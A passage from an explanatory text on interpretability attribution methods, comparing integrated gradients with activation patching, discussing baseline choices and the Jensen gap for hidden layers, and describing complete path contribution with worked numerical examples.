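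Zhang and Wang's own method, the second-order correction, adds half the output's second derivative along the patch to the gradient estimate. It is exact for a product of two factors. For the score that rises from 20 to 180, the gradient at the start gives 80 and the second-order term adds another 80, for the correct total of 160.

This comparison computes integrated gradients by changing only one attention head at a time. By completeness, the integral should then equal the patching effect exactly, so the comparison doesn't test how the method divides a product between components. Because the two should be equal, the remaining errors are puzzling. On Pythia-410M, the error was 18.8%, and using about 40 steps instead of 10 didn't reduce it, so the integral and the intervention apparently didn't measure quite the same thing.

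Different methods can also lead to different circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared EAP-IG with RelP on six tasks and five models, using attention heads and MLP blocks as the components. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The choice of method could therefore affect the circuit more than the choice of task.

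### Baselines for hidden layers

A hidden layer has no obvious baseline like a black image or last year's prices. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists three values used to replace a component's activation: zero, the activation's mean over a dataset, and its value on another input. It reports the objection that zeros and means take the model too far from activations it could have.

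Means have a further problem when we trace credit through several layers, because the mean output can differ from the output at the mean input (the Jensen gap) at every layer. Suppose a position has an attention weight of 0.9 and a value of 4 in half of all prompts, and a weight of 0.1 and a value of 0 in the other half. The mean weight is 0.5 and the mean value is 2, so the position contributes 1 to the head's output at these means, although its average contribution across prompts is 1.8.

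In a prompt where the weight is 0.9 and the value is 4, the position adds 3.6. When the weight and the value are measured from their means, there is 2.6 to divide between them. At the next layer, the same contribution is measured from its own mean of 1.8, which leaves only 1.8 to pass back. Each step satisfies completeness on its own, but the two steps combined are off by 0.8, the covariance of the weight and the value.

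One solution is to choose a baseline only for the model's input and let the model compute the baseline for every later layer. If the baseline prompt gives a weight of 0.1 and a value of 0, the position adds 0, and the next layer starts from 0 as well. Cui and Fan use this approach in their version of integrated gradients.

Someone still has to choose the baseline prompt. Swapping two names produces a suitable baseline for indirect object identification, but most text has no such obvious alternative. Jafari and colleagues list freely generated text without a known alternative prompt among the remaining harder cases.

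### Credit for whole routes

With a baseline at the input, the chain rule can divide credit more finely than by component. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, assign a number to every route through the network, meaning a sequence of neurons from the input to the output. As the input moves in a straight line from the baseline, they multiply the derivatives along the route by the small change in its input, and integrate. For a route from input x through neurons a₁ and a₂ to the output y,

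credit of the route = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂a₂)(∂a₂/∂a₁)(∂a₁/∂x)(dx/dt) dt.

Adding up all routes that start at one input gives that input's integrated gradient. Adding up all routes through one neuron gives its conductance, and all routes together give the change in output.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes a + b − ab. Each input reaches the output both directly and through a neuron that computes the product. With a zero baseline and both inputs at 1, the output is 1.

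| Route | Credit | Effect of removing only this route |
|---|---|---|
| a, direct | 1 | 1 |
| b, direct | 1 | 1 |
| a, through the product | −1/2 | −1 |
| b, through the product | −1/2 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 |

The removal effects count the product twice, while the route credits are straight-line shares and split it equally. Routes have the advantage of showing cancellation. If b is 2 instead, a's credit is zero because its direct route contributes 1 and its route through the product contributes −1.

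The number of routes grows exponentially with depth, but Liu and colleagues have an algorithm that finds the strongest ones without listing them all. In a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ routes, it found the top 100,000 in 11 minutes. Language models are much harder, since storing the derivatives between just one pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes. The main experiments therefore use image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina.

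The researchers tested how much the baseline matters by studying 16,384 routes through one neuron of a network that recognises handwritten digits. They used 1,012 images of the digit 3 and compared a black baseline with grey, white and the average image. The lists of the 10, 100 and 1,000 strongest routes generally overlapped by about 80% across baselines. On most images, almost all the routes also kept their signs.

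On a few images, nearly every route's credit changed sign. This happened only when the neuron's activation on the image lay between its activations on the two baselines. If the activation is 0.2 on the image, 0 on the black baseline and 0.5 on the grey one, it rises along the line from the black baseline and falls along the line from the grey one. Liu and colleagues explain that the credits then account for an increase with one baseline and a decrease with the other. These comparisons cover only 526 to 560 of the images, depending on the baseline, because every route had zero credit on the rest.

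In the retina model, switching the baseline from an average image to uniform grey barely changed the ranking of the 256 routes between cell types (correlation 0.96). The amount of cancellation changed more, with the routes' absolute contributions typically summing to 6.2 times the net output for the average image and 8.2 times for grey. Liu and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads in an image transformer, but with only one baseline, so it is unknown how much the routes through attention depend on that choice.
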